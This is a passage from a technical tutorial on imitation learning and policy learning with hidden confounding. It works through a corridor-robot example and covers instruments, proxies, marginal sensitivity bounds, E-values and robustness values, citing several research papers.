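Checking the actions separately in the original diagram can give the wrong answer. In one of Kumor and colleagues' examples, two hidden coins U₁ and U₂ each show 0 or 1. The expert's first action X₁ copies U₁. The log then records Z, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, and the expert's second action X₂ copies Z. The reward is 1 if X₁ + X₂ + U₂ is even, which is always true for the expert. This diagram satisfies an older criterion designed for estimating the effects of a series of actions. But an imitator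 cannot see U₁ when it chooses X₁, and Z alone contains no information about U₂, so its average reward is 0.5 whatever it does.

Kumor and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds suitable inputs whenever they exist, in time polynomial in the size of the diagram. However, the number of inputs can grow with every step, which is impractical for a robot that acts thousands of times.

### The ant and the compass

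*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* reduces this problem by looking only at the last k steps. It assumes that no arrow in the diagram spans more than k steps and that the pattern of arrows repeats over time. The method runs the test on a diagram of k + 1 steps, then uses the resulting inputs throughout the episode.

The researchers tried this on a simulated ant that walks through a maze in a hidden wind. The expert knows the direction of the ant's body, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. In the diagram, arrows run into the compass from both body direction and wind, but none leave it. Using the compass as an input links its two causes. If the compass points east while the body faces north, for example, there is probably wind. This would connect the expert's movements, which depend on body direction, to the reward, which depends on the wind, so the test excludes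 the compass.

A second set of mazes used a simulated humanoid and a vibration sensor disturbed by earth tremors. The table shows each method's average success rate over four mazes, as a percentage of the expert's average.

| Learning method | Inputs chosen from the diagram | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| SQIL | 91.4% | 0.1% |
| IQ-Learn | 89.7% | 1.3% |
| Behavioural cloning | 73.8% | 5.6% |
| GAIL | 40.3% | 0.0% |

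SQIL trains a policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the expert's recorded steps and 0 for the policy's own. IQ-Learn infers action values that are consistent with the expert's choices. The paper introduces versions of both methods that choose their inputs from the diagram. Both methods train in the environment, which helps their policies recover from small errors that make a cloned policy fail in a long maze.

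The large gap between the columns appeared only when the wind pattern differed from the one in the demonstrations. Under the original pattern, SQIL, IQ-Learn and GAIL earned about as much with every input as with the chosen ones, so a test under those conditions would have missed the gap. The averages also hide a weak result in the largest humanoid maze, where even the expert succeeded only 7% of the time. Plain cloning with every input succeeded there in 5% of 100 episodes, and the new version of IQ-Learn in 3%.

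Most importantly, the researchers supplied the diagram themselves, and they knew that the wind affected the compass because they had built the simulator. A developer with a real robot has to get this information from people who understand the system, and one missing arrow can lead the method to select the wrong inputs. The ant also fails the full test because its body direction is hidden and affects the expert's actions. The theory therefore did not guarantee the ant's success, which shows that the remaining inputs were good enough in these mazes.

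The length of the window matters too. In the larger ant maze, windows of 1 to 10 steps worked well, while most methods did much worse with no past steps or with 100. Using a window assumes that the hidden variable does not influence events over a long period.

### Instruments

Some hidden variables, like the operating costs in the airline example, disturb the recorded actions without the expert's knowledge. The developer then wants to remove their influence, and can do so with an instrument, which is a recorded variable that is related to the policy's input, is unrelated to the hidden disturbance, and affects the action only through that input.

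Suppose an operator steers the corridor robot towards the centre by 0.5 degrees for each centimetre of drift. Draughts push the robot sideways and also turn its wheels, and the log records the resulting steering angle. The draughts account for 36% of the variance in drift, and each centimetre of drift they cause reduces the recorded correction by 0.5 degrees. A clone would learn to correct by only 0.5 − 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.32 degrees per centimetre.

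The robot's drift a few seconds earlier, before the current draught began, can serve as an instrumental variable. Suppose each extra centimetre of earlier drift predicts 0.8 centimetres of extra drift now and 0.4 degrees of extra correction by the operator. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives the operator's true response, 0.5 degrees per centimetre.

Shao and colleagues generalise this idea to cases where the expert also saw something that the log omits. They model the recorded action as

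aₜ = π_E(sₜ, cₜ) + nₜ,

where π_E is the expert's policy, sₜ is the recorded state, cₜ is what only the expert saw, and nₜ is noise with an average of zero that the expert did not see. They then look for a policy π that satisfies

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0,

where hₜ is the history up to time t and hₜ₋ₖ is the history up to k steps earlier. In words, the policy's errors must average zero whatever happened up to k steps ago. Their algorithm first learns to generate plausible recent histories from older ones. It then trains the policy to predict the expert's action from the generated histories, because the real ones contain traces of the current noise.

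This method works only if the noise is added to the action and is unrelated to the noise k steps earlier. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the value of k generally cannot be confirmed from the data. They also acknowledge that the method is unsuitable for much of healthcare, where hidden variables often interact with treatment in more complicated ways.

In a simulation of airline pricing, the method came closest to the expert's performance. Plain cloning and cloning with access to the history both scored little better than random actions, so the history didn't help without a correction for the noise. The method's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, and at k = 20 it did about as well as a method that removed the noise but ignored what the expert had seen.

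Their bound on the reward lost relative to the expert helps to explain this:

loss ≤ T²(κεν + 2δ).

T is the number of steps, ε measures how far the policy is from satisfying the equation above, κ depends on the noise, and ν increases as the instrument gets weaker. δ measures how much of what the expert saw can't be inferred from the history. The term 2δT² remains even with a perfect fit (ε = 0), so an instrument can remove noise but can't reveal a coin that can't be inferred from the history.

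In practice, the past state chosen as an instrument may be too recent to be valid. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) found that earlier methods did much worse when each disturbance affected three actions in a row instead of the two those methods assumed. Zeng, Nie and colleagues propose a test for whether a past state is a valid instrument. The test uses the candidate state to estimate the expert's response, subtracts that response from the recorded actions, and checks whether the remainder is statistically independent of the candidate. With enough demonstrations, the test identified a valid instrument more than 80% of the time in three simulated environments.

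The test cannot work if all relationships are linear and all noise is normally distributed. The estimation step makes the remainder uncorrelated with the candidate, and under those conditions uncorrelated variables are also independent, so every candidate passes. Zeng and colleagues' method also accepts the first candidate it fails to reject, so with few demonstrations it could accept an invalid instrument because the test was too weak to reject it.

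### Proxies

A proxy is a recorded variable that carries some information about the hidden one. One proxy only partly corrects an estimate, but two that are independent of each other given the hidden variable can sometimes correct it fully.

In the corridor, suppose the log includes the umbrella stand, which is full on 90% of wet runs and 10% of dry ones, and a weather forecast, which predicts rain on 80% of wet runs and 20% of dry ones. Neither affects the driving or the floor's grip. The engineer can tabulate the fast runs by forecast:

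| Forecast on fast runs | Umbrella stand full | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 18% | 86.5% |
| Dry | 10.6% | 94.4% |

The success rate is about 1.06 points lower for each additional percentage point of runs in which the stand is full. Over all runs, fast and slow, the stand is full 26% of the time. Extending the line from 18% to 26% lowers the estimated success rate from 86.5% to 78%, which is the true rate if every run is fast. This corrects the engineer's original estimate of 92.7%, even though the engineer doesn't know which floors were wet.

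Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, use the same calculation to find how an expert's action responds to the current state. Their proxies are the previous state, Z, and a noisy measurement of the hidden variable, W. For categorical variables, the formula is

P(action | do(s)) = P(action | Z, s) × P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ × P(W),

where the first two terms on the right are matrices and the last is a list of probabilities. In the corridor, the forecast takes the place of Z, the stand that of W, speed that of the state s, and success that of the action.

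The matrix can be inverted only if the proxies can distinguish as many situations as the hidden variable has values. If the floor could be dry, wet or icy, a stand that is either full or empty would not be enough. Weak proxies also make the result unreliable. In the corridor, the calculation divides by a difference of 7.4 percentage points in how often the stand is full. With 1,000 runs, only about 160 are fast runs with a forecast of rain, so the 18% figure alone has a standard error of about 3 points.

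Bo and Ghassami's policy picks the action that the expert would choose most often if someone set the current state by hand. This makes it less sensitive to changes in the measuring equipment, but the most common action is not always the best one. The corridor operators drove fast on 74% of runs, so such a policy would always drive fast and succeed 78% of the time, which is less often than a robot that always drives slowly.

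Bo and Ghassami tested their method on real intensive-care records with simulated treatment decisions, hiding the patients' lactate levels. When the measurement errors changed between training and testing, a clone that used the measurements became much less accurate, while their method remained stable. They scored accuracy by agreement with the simulated clinician, so the test doesn't show whether patients would have done better.

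Proxies can also correct rewards in reinforcement learning. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses past and present observations as proxies for a hidden context, such as a patient's frailty. It corrects the estimated rewards but still learns state transitions as an average over the expert's behaviour. The approach fails if the context changes independently at every step, because past observations then contain no information about the current context.

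Venkatesh and Malikopoulos' evidence is weak. In their simulated clinic, the corrected model earned about 1.4% more than an uncorrected one. The clinic also doesn't meet the conditions of their theorem, which requires an invertible matrix relating the full state to the previous observation. The clinic has eight full states (four health states times two risk profiles) but only four possible observations, so the matrix isn't square and has no inverse.

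### Acting in the environment, and self-delusion

An agent that can practise may discover the hidden variable from the results of its own actions. For example, if the hidden coin stays the same for a whole episode, the agent can gradually work out which side is up, even from unreliable feedback on its choices.

A learner trained only on demonstrations can fail at this because it mistakes its own choices for the expert's, as the cloned corridor robot did when it became more confident of a dry floor despite slipping. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) called such errors delusions in *Shaking the Foundations*. According to *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, they showed that a sequence model, which predicts each item from everything before it, draws wrong conclusions if it treats its past actions as observations instead of interventions. For example, an agent that guesses heads without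 seeing the coin learns nothing about the coin until it gets feedback.

The remedy is to train on episodes in which the learner acts and a simulator or an expert shows what it should have done. Swamy and colleagues proved in 2022 that a sequence model trained this way can eventually match an expert who knows a hidden context, if each episode is long enough and its history reveals the context.

Practice helps only if the hidden variable lasts long enough for the agent to learn about it and has visible effects. If someone flips the coin again before every choice, the history is useless and the agent stays at 0.5. The agent's early mistakes must also be tolerable. If the agent practices in a simulator, the simulator must include the hidden variable, so practice on a floor that is always dry would not help.

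Shao and colleagues' method avoids practice by learning from recorded histories. But those histories include past actions, so in principle the policy could also treat its own past actions as if the expert had chosen them.

### Choosing a correction

A developer can work through the options in this order, starting with the one that promises most:

1. **The log contains inputs that pass the diagram test.** Train the policy on those inputs and leave out the others. This can match the expert, provided the diagram is right.
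2. **The expert did not see the hidden variable, and it only added short-lived noise to the actions.** Use an older state or history as an instrument. The developer needs a defensible upper limit on how long the noise lasts.
3. **The hidden variable persists, and the agent can practise safely or consult an expert.** Train a policy that uses its history, and make sure that the training episodes include the learner's own actions.
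4. **The log contains two separate proxies that can distinguish all the relevant values of the hidden variable.** Use them to correct the estimated effect of each action. This can identify a better policy, but will not necessarily match the expert.

If there is more than one problem, the developer may have to combine corrections, as Shao and colleagues do for noise and missing context. The developer cannot establish most of these conditions from the log alone, and also needs to know how people collected the data and what they could see.

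Often none of the conditions holds. The original corridor log has no suitable inputs, instruments or proxies, and each run involves only one choice of speed. Longer tasks may be no easier, because exact imitation is generally impossible in decision processes with hidden confounding without further assumptions. The developer can still collect new data that include the missing variable. Until then, the existing data support only a range of possible effects, and its width depends on how strong the developer assumes the hidden variable could be.

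## Bounding the effect on a single decision

The corridor log puts bounds on the success rate of always driving fast, even with no assumptions about wetness. The 740 fast runs would go as before, with 686 successes and 54 failures. The log doesn't show how the 260 slow runs would have gone at high speed. If all of them had failed, always driving fast would succeed on 68.6% of runs, and if all had succeeded, on 94.6%. The true rate is 78%, because most of the slow runs were on wet floors and only about 94 of the 260 would have succeeded at high speed.

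By the same reasoning, the success rate of always driving slowly is between 20.8% and 94.8%. This range is wider because the operators seldom drove slowly. Collecting more runs would not narrow either range, since each new run would also show the outcome at only one speed.

Switching from always slow to always fast could therefore lower the success rate by as much as 26.2 percentage points or raise it by as much as 73.8. When there are two actions and each run either succeeds or fails, the range for this difference is always 100 points wide and includes zero, whatever the log contains. Choosing the action with the higher guaranteed success rate would favor fast driving (68.6% against 20.8%), even though slow driving is better in this corridor, because the gap between the guarantees mostly reflects how often the operators drove fast. To choose between the speeds, an engineer has to assume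 something about the hidden variable.

### The marginal sensitivity model

The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, limits how strongly a hidden variable can have influenced the recorded actions. Let e(x) be the propensity of an action given the recorded variables x, and e(x, u) its propensity given the hidden variable u as well. The odds of the action are its propensity divided by one minus its propensity. The model assumes that

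1/Γ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ.

Learning the hidden variable u can multiply or divide the odds of the action by at most Γ, the confounding strength. If Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. The model does not limit how strongly u affects the outcome, and u can stand for any number of hidden variables.

In the corridor log, e is the overall propensity to drive fast, 0.74, so the odds are 2.85. At Γ = 2, the true odds on any run must lie between 1.42 and 5.69, so the probability that the operators would have driven fast is between 59% and 85%.

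The propensity correction from earlier amounts to giving each outcome a weight of 1/e(x, u). The engineer doesn't know the true weights, but rearranging the assumption gives their range:

1 + (1/Γ)(1/e(x) − 1) ≤ 1/e(x, u) ≤ 1 + Γ(1/e(x) − 1).

At Γ = 2, the weight of a fast run lies between 1.18 and 1.70, and the weight of a slow run between 2.42 and 6.69.

The weights of the 740 fast runs must also add up to 1,000, the total number of runs, apart from chance variation, and so must the weights of the 260 slow runs. This is because each run stands for itself and for similar runs on which the operators chose the other speed. For example, if operators drive fast half the time in some situation, each fast run in that situation stands for two runs. If a log has recorded variables, the weights must add up in this way separately for each combination of their values. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for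 Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) proves that no other constraint is needed to bound the average outcome of an action, because any weights that satisfy both conditions describe a possible world that would have produced the same log.

### Finding the worst case

The lowest possible success rate for always driving fast at Γ = 2 follows in three steps:

1. Give the failures the highest allowed weight, 1.703. The 54 failures then stand for 92 runs.
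2. The weights must add up to 1,000, so the 686 successes stand for the other 908. Their average weight is 1.32, which is within the allowed range.
3. Always driving fast therefore succeeds on at least 90.8% of runs.

Slow driving's possible success rate is highest when each of the 52 failures has the lowest allowed weight, 2.423, so that together they represent 126 runs. The successes then represent the other 874, so always driving slowly succeeds on at most 87.4% of runs. If the operators' hidden information changed their odds by no more than a factor of 2, fast driving is better even in the worst case.

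For outcomes on a scale, such as blood pressure, Dorn and Guo find the lowest possible average by giving the highest weight to outcomes below a cut-off and the lowest weight to the rest. The cut-off has to give the weights the correct average, which happens when a fraction 1/(Γ + 1) of the cases with that action fall below it. At Γ = 2, that is a third of them.

The table repeats the corridor calculation for other confounding strengths.

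| Γ | Always fast: success at least | Always slow: success at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 91.8% | 84.9% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 87.4% |
| 2.74 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 85.1% | 91.8% |
| 25.6 | 69.5% | 94.2% |
| No limit | 68.6% | 94.8% |

The two columns meet at the critical value, Γ = 2.74. In this example, the critical value can also be found by dividing the failure rate of slow runs by that of fast runs (20%/7.3%). This shortcut works for outcomes of success or failure when failures are rare enough for all of them to take the extreme weight. Dorn and Guo also prove that the worst case for one action and the best case for the other can occur together in this model, so slow driving is better in some possible worlds when Γ exceeds 2.74.

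These figures don't include sampling error in the logged proportions. With only 54 fast failures and 52 slow ones, a 95% confidence interval for the critical value runs from about 1.9 to 3.9. More runs would narrow that interval, but not the range of success rates that a given Γ allows.

The guarantee at Γ = 2 is false in the real corridor, where always driving fast succeeds on only 78% of runs. The operators' odds of driving fast were 9 to 1 on a dry floor and 1 to 9 on a wet one. Their overall odds were 2.85, so a dry floor multiplied the odds by 3.2 and a wet floor divided them by 25.6. The true confounding strength is the larger factor, 25.6. At that value the bounds contain the true success rate, but they are almost as wide as bounds computed without any assumptions. A critical value of 2.74 is reassuring only if there is good reason to think that the operators' hidden information changed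 their odds by a smaller factor than that.

### Leaving the baseline only with good evidence

Most developers already have a policy in use, such as a standard treatment, and need to know whether to replace it. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, build a learning method around this choice. Let V(π) be the average loss under policy π, where lower is better, and π₀ the baseline policy. The regret of π is V(π) − V(π₀), so a negative regret means an improvement. Their method looks for the policy that solves

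minimise over π: the maximum over allowed weights W of V(π; W) − V(π₀; W).

The baseline's regret against itself is zero under any weights. If the method can choose the baseline, the lowest worst-case regret it can achieve is at most zero. The method then returns the baseline unless another policy does better under every set of weights that Γ allows.

To compute this, the algorithm alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy. For a fixed policy, it sorts the records for each action by how much they count against the new policy compared with the old one. The worst weights are the lowest allowed up to some cut-off in that order and the highest allowed after it, so the algorithm only has to find the cut-off. It then adjusts the policy slightly to do better under those weights and repeats.

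Kallus and Zhou prove that the learned policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records. The guarantee holds only if the true weights lie within the range Γ allows.

The choice of baseline affects the result. Suppose the corridor engineer uses the exact bounds in the table, with always driving slowly as the baseline. At Γ = 2, fast driving is at least 3.4 points better, so the robot switches to fast. Above Γ = 2.74, it stays slow. If the baseline is always driving fast, the log never supports a switch to slow driving, so the robot stays fast at every Γ. At the true confounding strength, the robot therefore keeps whichever baseline the engineer chose.

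### Hormone therapy

Kallus and Zhou tested their method on data from the Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme that ran an observational study alongside a randomised trial of hormone replacement therapy. In the observational study, hormones appeared to reduce coronary heart disease by 40 to 50%. In the trial, however, the hormone group had more heart disease, and the investigators stopped that part early because of harm. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

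A common explanation is that women who chose hormones also tended to exercise more and eat better, and that the records did not include these habits. Confounding could also have worked in the opposite direction, because women with more severe symptoms were more likely to get a prescription.

The test used systolic blood pressure as the outcome instead of heart disease. Kallus and Zhou subtracted an artificial bonus of 0.5 to 1.5 points from the blood pressure of each woman who took hormones, to represent benefits such as relief from menopausal symptoms. They learned policies from 48,458 observational records and scored them on 13,594 women in the trial, which had assigned hormones at random. The baseline was to treat nobody.

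With a bonus of 0.93 points, two ordinary methods that assume no hidden confounding produced policies that did worse than treating nobody. The robust policy did 0.47 points better than the baseline at Γ ≈ 1.2, but 0.24 points worse at Γ ≈ 1.05, where it allowed for almost no confounding. At Γ ≈ 2.1, it matched the baseline.

The robust method's advantage depended on the size of the bonus. When the bonus was small, the method mostly avoided harm but had little room to improve on the baseline. When it was large, the ordinary weighting method did better because it treated more women. With a bonus of 1.21 points and Γ ≈ 1.15, the robust policy did 0.48 points worse than treating nobody, though half a point of blood pressure is a small difference. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because nobody knows the true confounding strength in the observational study and the trial estimates contain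 chance error. The study is better evidence that ordinary methods can go wrong on real confounded data than that any particular Γ makes a policy safe.

### Tighter bounds

Kallus and Zhou's calculation is looser than the one in the table. It keeps each weight within its range but divides by the sum of the weights instead of requiring them to add up to 1,000. At Γ = 2, it can therefore give every fast failure the highest weight and every fast success the lowest. This lowers the guarantee for fast driving from 90.8% to 89.8% and raises the limit for slow driving from 87.4% to 91.7%. With slow driving as the baseline, the method would not switch to fast driving at any Γ above 1.78, although the log supports fast driving up to 2.74. Slow driving is the right choice here, but only because the true confounding is far stronger than either value of Γ.

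Recorded variables can make the older bounds much looser. In Dorn and Guo's example, a coin flip decides who gets a treatment, and the outcome equals a recorded variable x plus noise. At Γ = 2, the exact range for the average treated outcome is −0.27 to 0.27, however much x varies. The older range grows with the spread of x, and is more than three times as wide as the exact range if x has a standard deviation of 3. It is wider because the older calculation allows weights that would make treatment rarer among people with a high x, which is inconsistent with the log.

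Dorn and Guo remove this slack by requiring the weights to average correctly at every value of x. They prove that one condition is enough, which is that the weights must reproduce the average of a particular predicted quantile of the outcome, such as the value that a third of people with the same x fall below. In large samples, a poor prediction of the quantile makes the bounds too wide rather than too narrow. In one simulation with only 500 records, however, intervals meant to cover the true range 90% of the time covered it about 85% of the time. The guarantees also require a continuous outcome, although the exact bounds apply to success or failure too.

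The analysis also shows that a conclusion is harder to overturn when the estimated effect is large and when the recorded variables predict the outcome well. If the action and the recorded variables predicted the outcome perfectly, a hidden variable could not change the estimate.

Later work applied the exact bounds to policy learning. In *Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023), Ishikawa and He approximated the condition on the weights with kernel regression, which also allows continuous actions, such as doses. In *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (2024), Ishikawa, He and Kanamori proved that policies learned with the exact bound approach the best worst-case policy as the amount of data grows.

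*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search for the worst weights with a formula. It then corrects for errors in the estimated propensities and outcomes, which gives the resulting estimate the lowest possible variance in large samples. The table shows how much the learned policies in the paper's simulations reduced average loss compared with choosing at random. Both robust methods were given the true confounding strength.

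| True confounding strength | Ordinary weighting | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Allowing for confounding gave slightly worse results when confounding was weak and much better results when it was strong. In another test, where the true strength was 7, Kallus and Zhou's method got worse as Γ rose above 7, while the newer method continued to do well. The older method avoids harm by returning to its baseline. Hess and colleagues criticise it for doing so quickly, but this looks like a fault here partly because the baseline used for comparison is random choice, which few developers would want to keep.

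The two methods also have different goals. Hess and colleagues' main method minimises the worst-case loss without comparing it with a baseline. The two goals can lead to different choices in the corridor, although Hess and colleagues describe them as equivalent. Fast driving has a higher guaranteed success rate than slow driving at every Γ, so a robot that maximised that rate would always drive fast, whereas one that minimised worst-case regret against slow driving would drive slowly whenever Γ was above 2.74. The paper also provides a version that compares policies with a baseline, which a developer with a trusted baseline should use.

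They also tested their method on data from the International Stroke Trial, which compared aspirin, heparin, both and neither. To create confounding, they removed 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then deleted the blood pressure readings. The best policy tested came from their method at Γ = 24. A developer would not normally have the trial data used to identify this value.

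*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the exact bounds with standard machine-learning tools, such as random forests, whose propensity estimates converge too slowly for Kallus and Zhou's guarantees. In data on an American job-training programme, a policy that ignored hidden confounding would have trained nearly everyone. As the allowed confounding grew, the robust policy narrowed to people with more education but lower past earnings. In data on Head Start, a preschool programme, the ordinary policy would have enrolled no children, while the robust one gave priority to disadvantaged children, so allowing for confounding can increase intervention as well as reduce it. These results show that the recommendations are sensitive to hidden confounding, but not which ones would have led to better outcomes.

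### Precomputing the bounds

Most methods need a new calculation for every dataset, action and value of Γ. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (Javurek, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to predict the bounds directly from a dataset. The training examples come from simulations in which the researchers know how the hidden variable works. To find the correct bounds for an example, they search for the distribution of the hidden variable that pushes the effect as far as possible, with a penalty for confounding strength. They then gradually reduce the penalty, starting each search from the previous solution, to get bounds for a range of strengths.

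For the marginal sensitivity model, training the network on 10,000 simulated datasets took almost 20 hours on one graphics processor. The network then produced a batch of bounds in about three seconds. On new simulated cases, its 90% intervals contained the exact upper bound 90.3% of the time and the exact lower bound 89.5%.

The network is well suited to scanning many actions and confounding strengths, but a predicted bound can be too narrow, and the simulated tests don't show how accurate the network is on data unlike its training examples. The marginal model has an exact formula, so a developer can use it to check the few bounds that a decision depends on. The training method also applies to models without one, where speed would be more valuable, but the reported accuracy figures are only for the marginal model.

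### What other sensitivity models limit

The meaning of Γ depends on the model. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's 1987 model, common in studies of matched pairs, assumes that the odds of getting the action differ by a factor of at most Γ between two cases with the same recorded variables. The marginal model instead compares each case with the average for its recorded variables. In the corridor, the odds of driving fast are 9 on a dry floor and 1/9 on a wet one, so Rosenbaum's Γ is 81, while the marginal Γ is 25.6.

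A limit in Rosenbaum's model implies the same limit in the marginal model, because the average odds lie between the two extremes and no case can be further from the average than the extremes are from each other. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) uses this relationship to derive bounds. A limit in the marginal model does not imply the same limit in Rosenbaum's, because two cases that each differ from the average by a factor of 3, in opposite directions, differ from each other by a factor of 9. An engineer who uses a Γ meant for the marginal model in Rosenbaum's may therefore get bounds that are too narrow. Dorn and Guo add that in Rosenbaum's model the worst cases for two actions may not be able to occur together, which makes it harder to find exact bounds on the difference between the actions.

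Both models limit the most extreme case, however rare it is. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) reports the criticism that this is too pessimistic, because a single value of the recorded variables can determine Γ. The paper proposes limiting the average difference between the two propensities instead. Ishikawa and He's version limits the average divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They recommend it when the odds are far from their estimated values in a few situations but close elsewhere.

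A second corridor with the same operators, but wet floors on only 1% of runs, shows the difference. Always driving fast succeeds on 94.2% of runs there. The log gives an estimate of 94.9%, so the hidden variable adds little error. But the marginal Γ rises from 25.6 to 74, because driving slowly on a wet floor is now a larger departure from the operators' usual behaviour. With Γ at 74, the model's lower bound on the success rate is only 84.8%, barely above the 84.7% that holds without any assumptions. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure, instead falls from 0.31 to 0.018, and a limit of 0.018 gives a lower bound of 90%.

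As a compromise, Kallus and Zhou keep the limit on each weight and also limit how far the weights can depart from their estimated values on average. This suits a log if the engineer thinks operators usually based their decisions on the recorded variables but made occasional exceptions.

In the worst case, all the deviation that a limit on the average allows can fall on a small group, so the bounds may be too wide to be useful for a policy that changes decisions only for that group. An engineer who judges the average from typical runs may also overlook a rare situation in which the operators behaved very differently, and so set the limit too low.

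Strong confounding can leave all these models with wide bounds. Bertsimas, Imai and Li (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data*, attribute the marginal model's problem to its reliance on untreated patients' outcomes. The model reweights these outcomes to estimate how treated patients would have done without treatment, but they are a poor guide if a hidden variable makes the two groups very different.

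Their alternative also uses the treated patients' outcomes. It assumes that without treatment, the distribution of those outcomes would have had nearly the same shape but could have been higher or lower overall. This is reasonable if the treatment has a similar effect on everyone. For example, a drug might lower most patients' blood pressure by about the same amount, even when a hidden variable has a large effect on blood pressure. The assumption would be poor in the corridor, where fast driving raises the success rate by 15 points on a dry floor and lowers it by 70 on a wet one.

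## Choosing how strong a hidden variable to allow for

The bounds in the last section hold only if Γ is at least as large as the true confounding strength. An engineer can't determine that strength from the log, so choosing Γ requires information from another source. The critical value of 2.74 measures how much confounding would overturn the case for fast driving, not how much there is. For example, the imaginary corridor from earlier in which a wet floor makes no difference has the same log and therefore the same critical value, but its true confounding strength is 1 instead of 25.6.

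### Recorded variables as a yardstick

A common approach is to pretend that a recorded feature is missing. The developer estimates the propensity of each action with and without the feature, and the factor by which the odds change is the confounding that hiding it would have created. The developer then assumes that the real hidden variable is no stronger than the strongest recorded feature.

Jin and colleagues did this with the Head Start data, which covered 3,826 children who attended Head Start, another preschool or none. Dropping family income changed the odds most, by a factor of 3.6, so they set Γ to 3.6. Dropping the mother's aptitude test score changed the odds by a factor of 2.55, and dropping the child's sex changed them least, by a factor of 1.5. Each factor is a 95th percentile across children, so some children's odds changed by more, although the marginal sensitivity model is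 meant to limit the change for every child.

The same figures show how the method can fail. If the survey had omitted income, the strongest remaining feature would have suggested a Γ of about 2.6, although income had a strength of 3.6.

The error can be much larger. Suppose the corridor log includes the umbrella stand. The operators drove fast on 35% of runs when it was full and 88% when it was empty, compared with 74% overall, so dropping the stand changes the odds by a factor of up to 5.4, far below the 25.6 for wetness. Recording the stand also raises the true strength of wetness to 65, because the odds of fast driving are 7.2 when the stand is empty but still 1/9 if the floor is wet. If the only recorded feature were the battery level, which the operators ignored, dropping it would change the odds by a factor of 1, which is no change at all.

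*An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that measures of this kind compare recorded with unrecorded variables, so their value depends on which variables happened to be recorded. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues add in *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) that no theorem connects the calibrated strength to the true strength, even with unlimited data. The comparison is most reasonable when researchers chose what to record because they thought it mattered, as in a well-designed health survey. It is less reasonable for a robot's log, which mostly contains whatever its sensors happened to measure.

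If part of the process was randomized, a developer can use that randomization to calibrate Γ instead. In the job-training data, a random draw determined who was eligible, but about 23% of people did not follow their assignment. Jin and colleagues used the draw as an instrument to calculate bounds that do not depend on Γ. They then looked for the smallest Γ that gave equally cautious lower bounds for 80% of people. This was 2.5 for bounds on the effect of training and 4.5 for bounds on earnings with and without training. But the policies they discuss use a Γ of 2 or less. At 2.5, their less cautious rule trained only about 5% of people, and their more cautious rule trained almost nobody from 1.5 onward. They describe the choice of Γ as unresolved.

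### The E-value and the robustness value

Two widely used measures express the critical strength in other units. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value in 2017. It starts from a risk ratio, RR, which is how many times more common an outcome is under one action than under the other. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden variable would need with both the action and the outcome to explain the whole difference:

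E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the corridor log, slow runs fail 2.74 times as often as fast ones, so E = 2.74 + √(2.74 × 1.74) = 4.9. Wetness exceeds this in both of its associations. Wet floors are 25.6 times as common among slow runs as among fast ones, and a fast run is 18 times as likely to fail on a wet floor as on a dry one. The E-value is higher than the critical value because it also limits how strongly the hidden variable is linked to the outcome. If that link could be arbitrarily strong, a hidden variable 2.74 times as common among slow runs as among fast ones would be enough to explain the difference in failure rates.

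The E-value also depends on whether the analyst counts failures or successes. In the same log, fast runs succeed 1.16 times as often as slow ones, which gives an E-value of only 1.6.

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett's robustness value, from 2020, applies to linear regression. It is the share of the remaining variation that a hidden variable would have to explain in both the action and the outcome to reduce the estimated effect to zero. If R² is the share of variation in the outcome that the action accounts for, once the recorded variables have explained what they can, then

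RV² / (1 − RV) = R² / (1 − R²).

Speed accounts for 3.3% of the variation in success in the corridor log, so the robustness value is 16.8%. Wetness explains 53% of the variation in speed but only 4% of the remaining variation in success. Although 4% is well below the robustness value, adding wetness to the regression turns the 12.7-point advantage of fast driving into a 2-point disadvantage. A hidden variable that is weakly related to either speed or success can make up for it with a strong relation to the other, which a single robustness value doesn't show.

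Cinelli and Hazlett therefore also recommend reporting an extreme scenario, which *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes. In this scenario, the hidden variable explains all the remaining variation in the outcome. In the corridor, such a variable would need to explain only 3.3% of the variation in speed.

*Long Story Short* (2021) extends the robustness value to estimates from flexible machine-learning models. In its example, which estimates how demand responds to price, the robustness values are about 1% to 2%. The paper concludes that unmeasured differences in income could plausibly overturn the result. This conclusion is useful because it ties the rough strength required to a specific candidate, and without a candidate it is hard to judge whether 2% is a lot.

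### A Windows feature with a known answer

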